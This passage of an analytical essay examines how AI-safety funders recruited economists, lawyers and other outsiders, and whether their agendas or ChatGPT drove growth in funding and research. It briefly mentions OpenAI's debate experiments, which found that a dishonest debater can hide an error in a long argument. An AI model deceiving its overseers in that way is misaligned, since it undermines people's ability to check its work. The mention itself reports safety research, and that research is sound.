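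In this dataset, money for AI governance rises about 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The compiler says governance exploded after ChatGPT. But the series can't be complete, because it has only $3.6 million for 2021, when Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million for CSET. The dataset mentions CSET's original $55 million, but the annual figures evidently don't include it. CSET received about $102 million for the seven years from 2019 to 2025, which would add $14.6 million a year if spread evenly.

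| Year | Governance money in the dataset | With CSET's funding added |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million |
| 2020 | $1.5 million | $16 million |
| 2021 | $3.6 million | $18 million |
| 2022 | $10.3 million | $25 million |
| 2023 | $18.4 million | $33 million |

With CSET included, funding doubles between 2020 and 2023 instead of growing twelvefold, and it rises most steeply in 2019, well before ChatGPT. If much of CSET's work on China counts as ordinary technology policy, only part of its funding belongs in the total, so a fair figure may lie between the two columns.

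Interpretability seems to show the opposite pattern. In the dataset, papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, while itemised grants over the whole period totalled only about $1.04 million. By the compiler's measure, that is about 37 times as many papers as expected from that funding. However, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists a $2.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI for interpretability in November 2023. That grant is larger than the dataset's total, and adding it would reduce the factor from 37 to about 11.

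The total also omits salaries at AI companies. Anthropic's own staff have done much of the best-known work on interpretability, so researchers can appear to have taken up a topic unpaid when an employer was paying them.

The compiler's claim that money ran "ahead" of papers in governance, and behind them in interpretability, is mainly about amounts, not timing. The measure compares each topic's papers per dollar with the average for the field. Suppose the average is ten papers for every $1 million. A topic with $10 million and 50 papers has half as many papers as expected, so money counts as ahead by a factor of two. That would be true even if every paper had come out before the first grant. The agenda-first account holds only if the money came earlier, which this ratio can't establish.

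The compiler warns that the number of events in a period reflects how thoroughly it was searched. The compiler searched recent years much more closely than the decade after 2005, so the record number of new organisations in 2024 may partly reflect a better search. Counting papers by keyword is also rough. A phrase may become common only years after the research begins, and broad phrases catch unrelated papers. When the compiler stopped searching for the word "interpretability" on its own, the count for that topic fell severalfold. Keyword counts also understate governance research, which often appears in reports and law review articles that never reach a preprint server. CSET alone had produced more than 120 reports by 2021.

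If money did come first in governance, that would fit the agenda-first account but not prove it. A grant goes on record soon after a funder approves it, whereas a legal article can take two years to write and publish. If a lawyer and a funder both took up AI in December 2022 after trying ChatGPT, the grant could be in a database by the following summer and the article in print only in 2025, even though neither caused the other. The dataset also doesn't list who received each grant, so it can't show whether the money brought in a new lawyer or kept an existing team employed.

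### The experts that funders passed over

While funders were trying to interest economists and philosophers in AI, AI ethics researchers were already studying the harms of systems in use, such as algorithmic bias, surveillance and discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* measures how often these researchers work with people in AI safety.

The study began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, followed by a check with a language model, reduced them to 6,442. The study classed each author as safety, ethics or mixed, depending on which terms matched their papers. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-author links joined people on the same side, compared with about 50% expected if the two sides had paired at random.

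The separation is real, but the headline figure overstates it because the calculation apparently leaves out mixed authors, who made up 51% of those with two or more papers. The study also counted how many pairs of authors were connected by a chain of up to five co-author links. Such chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, but only 15.0% of pairs in which both authors worked on ethics. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

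The study has no data on funding, and most economists and lawyers publish elsewhere. But its list of ethics terms includes job automation, economic displacement, AI regulation and meaningful human control, and AI risk funders have paid for work on all of these, including Heather Roff's project on weapons in 2015. Funders therefore supported some of what the study calls ethics, but they mostly passed over specialists in bias, discrimination and surveillance. Coefficient Giving's governance call excluded such work unless it had a bearing on catastrophe. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a count from within the field, makes a similar distinction by deliberately excluding spending on fairness, privacy, ethics and the labour market.

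The first list of questions, from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, was broader. It included the question of how far society could protect privacy as AI got better at interpreting surveillance footage, which would fit easily into an AI ethics conference.

Funders could defend the later, narrower lists by pointing out that other donors support work on discrimination. Some ethics researchers would probably have refused the money anyway, since they regard talk of extinction as a distraction from harm that is already happening. But specialists in algorithmic discrimination have a rival view of which questions matter, so they would have been more likely to challenge the agenda than growth economists, who can apply their methods to the funder's question. If funders mainly recruited people without such a view, it is less surprising that few recruits changed the funders' questions.

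### Insiders, outsiders and their terms

When outsiders and credentialed insiders worked on the same project, the insiders usually decided its direction. CSET hired former intelligence and defence officials, but its director and head of strategy were already concerned about AI risks when they arrived. OpenAI advertised for social scientists, yet people already working on AI safety ran the debate experiments. Even in the 2015 grant competition, which was unusually open to newcomers, the grant for a policy centre went to two existing institutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

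Open Philanthropy deliberately recruited both insiders, whom it helped gain credentials, and outsiders, whom it paid for their expertise. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* describes scholarships and career advice for capable people who already have "a passion" for making transformative AI turn out well. It lists the grants to CSET separately, under training and advice for governments and companies.

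Some economists fit neither description, because they had taken up the subject before the grant was made. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records $109,564 for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI, about five years after he and Philip Trammell surveyed the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* describes a gift of $120,000 for a meeting that Erik Brynjolfsson's laboratory helped organise. Brynjolfsson had already advised the Future of Life Institute in 2015. The funding may have led to more work, but it can't explain why either economist took up the subject.

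What the funder or company asked for matters as much as the recruit's background. OpenAI asked whether people could judge debates correctly, and Open Philanthropy asked whether economic growth could reach 30% a year. These questions were specific enough for anyone to check whether the research answered them, so these cases are good tests of commissioned recruitment. Open-ended briefs, such as those Open Philanthropy gave to CSET and to Jason Matheny at RAND, are harder to assess because the funder's main influence is its choice of people.

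Recruits given an open brief can also write the questions themselves. Open Philanthropy paid $16,587 for a retreat at which economics doctoral students would develop a research agenda on mechanism design for AI safety. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. For example, an auction can be designed so that bidders do best by stating what an item is really worth to them, and similar rules might encourage an AI to report honestly. Open Philanthropy chose the broad subject and left the students to decide which questions deserved work. It is unknown whether anyone later funded work on those questions.

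Academic posts and company jobs differ mainly in what outsiders can see. Professors normally publish under their own names and can criticise a sponsor without losing their posts. Google gives its outside economists unrestricted money, which should make criticism easier, though those who want another grant may still be careful. Company economists can talk to the people who decide what to build, but any influence they have may leave no public record. An entry of "unknown" in the table's agenda column is therefore weaker evidence of no influence for a company than for a foundation that publishes its strategy.

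It is also harder to tell why a recruit hasn't published on a topic when they work for a company. An economist who publishes nothing on job losses may have found nothing, may be working on something else, or may have met the kind of resistance Tom Cunningham reportedly described at OpenAI. At a university, the reason would usually be one of the first two.

### ChatGPT as a common cause

Seven of the twelve cases began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022: the 2015 competition, the growth report, CSET, the information-security appeal, OpenAI's 2019 call, LawAI and the philosophy fellowship. ChatGPT can't have prompted any of them, though it may have affected what happened afterwards. Publicity may have played a smaller part in 2015, when, as Kumar noted, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were also voicing concern about AI.

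Research on AI safety was also already growing quickly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reports that the number of articles rose by 315% between 2017 and 2022, or about 33% a year. The Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* gives 312% for 2018 to 2023, almost the same annual rate, even though that period includes the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

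The July 2026 dataset shows a sharper break. Its count of safety papers, which includes each paper only once, rises 22% in 2022, 108% in 2023 and 146% in 2024. Some of the difference probably comes from the methods, because preprints appear sooner than journal articles and phrases such as "AI safety" became fashionable. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* avoids part of this problem by having a language model read every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. Safety's share of those papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, so the growth was not just due to an increase in AI papers. ChatGPT very likely sped up a trend that had already begun.

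These counts mostly cover computer scientists. For economists and lawyers, we need to check whether people without an offer from a funder or AI company took up the same questions at the same time. Economists clearly did so for jobs and productivity, and those whom OpenAI and Anthropic now fund would have had good reason to study AI anyway. Weil also seems not to have needed a grant to start developing his argument about liability. The release of ChatGPT explains the timing here at least as well as any funder's agenda does.

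This explanation fits RAND's report on model weights less well, because in 2019 Open Philanthropy's staff had already described the danger of theft. It only partly fits Google DeepMind's question about an economy after AGI. Economists had discussed that question before the company advertised a job on it, but without the job, Alex Imas might have kept studying mainly how psychology affects economic choices.

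ChatGPT seems to have increased the number of applicants more than it changed who funds the research. Manifund observes that donations are rising steeply in 2026, but that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from people newly concerned about its risks, so most of the philanthropists who pay for research after ChatGPT had written about their concerns before it. LawAI, meanwhile, received almost ten times as many applications for its seasonal fellowships in 2025 as in 2024, although more advertising or better terms could account for part of the increase.

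So the common-cause and agenda-first accounts could both be partly right. A public event can make thousands of people want to work on AI, while funders choose which of them to pay based on the questions the funders already had. A lawyer who became interested in AI in 2023 might have written about copyright, discrimination or catastrophic accidents. If only work on catastrophic accidents attracted a fellowship, the fellowship would explain why the lawyer chose that question, but not why the lawyer became interested in AI.

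### When recruits changed the questions

Only two of the twelve cases include a change of agenda traceable to the people doing the work. OpenAI's debate team turned from human experiments towards machine learning and theory after finding that a dishonest debater could hide an error in a long argument. LawAI's founders developed the idea of AI agents that obey the law, and the institute now recruits other lawyers to study it. Neither change was clearly the work of outsiders.

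CSET is a partial third case. Its outsiders changed what it studied, but there is no clear evidence that they changed what Open Philanthropy wanted to know. The philosophy fellowship may be another, if the Center for AI Safety took up AI wellbeing because of its fellows.

In the two clearest cases, the people who produced the result also helped to decide what to do next. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano could change their own experiments when they found a flaw in debate, without having to persuade a foundation first. Christoph Winter led the institute that adopted law-following AI as a subject. CSET's analysts had some of the same freedom within their own organisation, but the economists who reviewed the growth report did not have it. Benjamin Jones raised a serious objection about bottlenecks, but as an outside reviewer he did not decide what Open Philanthropy would study next.

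Recruits also seem more likely to change the research agenda if they stay longer. The debate team worked on the problem for more than a year, and Winter had led his organisation for about five years when *Law-Following AI* appeared. A seven-month fellowship or a six-month grant is long enough to write a paper, but the recruit will often have left before the funder or company next revises its questions. The economists at Google DeepMind have longer appointments and a broad brief, so they may have a better chance of changing the agenda than most academic grantees, although outsiders might never learn if they did.

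An open brief helps but does not seem to be necessary. OpenAI's debate team started with a narrow question and changed direction because the answer counted against the method. LawAI's founders had much more freedom and used it to add a question. With so few examples, other explanations are possible. Insiders may be better placed to see which results matter, or people may more easily accept an awkward conclusion from a colleague than from a stranger.

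The two cases may also stand out because the people involved wrote down how their thinking had changed. Barnes and Christiano published their reasons for changing direction. Open Philanthropy was similarly candid in its review of the 2015 competition. It reported that the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, but judged the programme mainly by whether it had helped the field grow, and named few individual projects. One of those papers could have changed a funder's mind about a question in law or economics without the review mentioning it.
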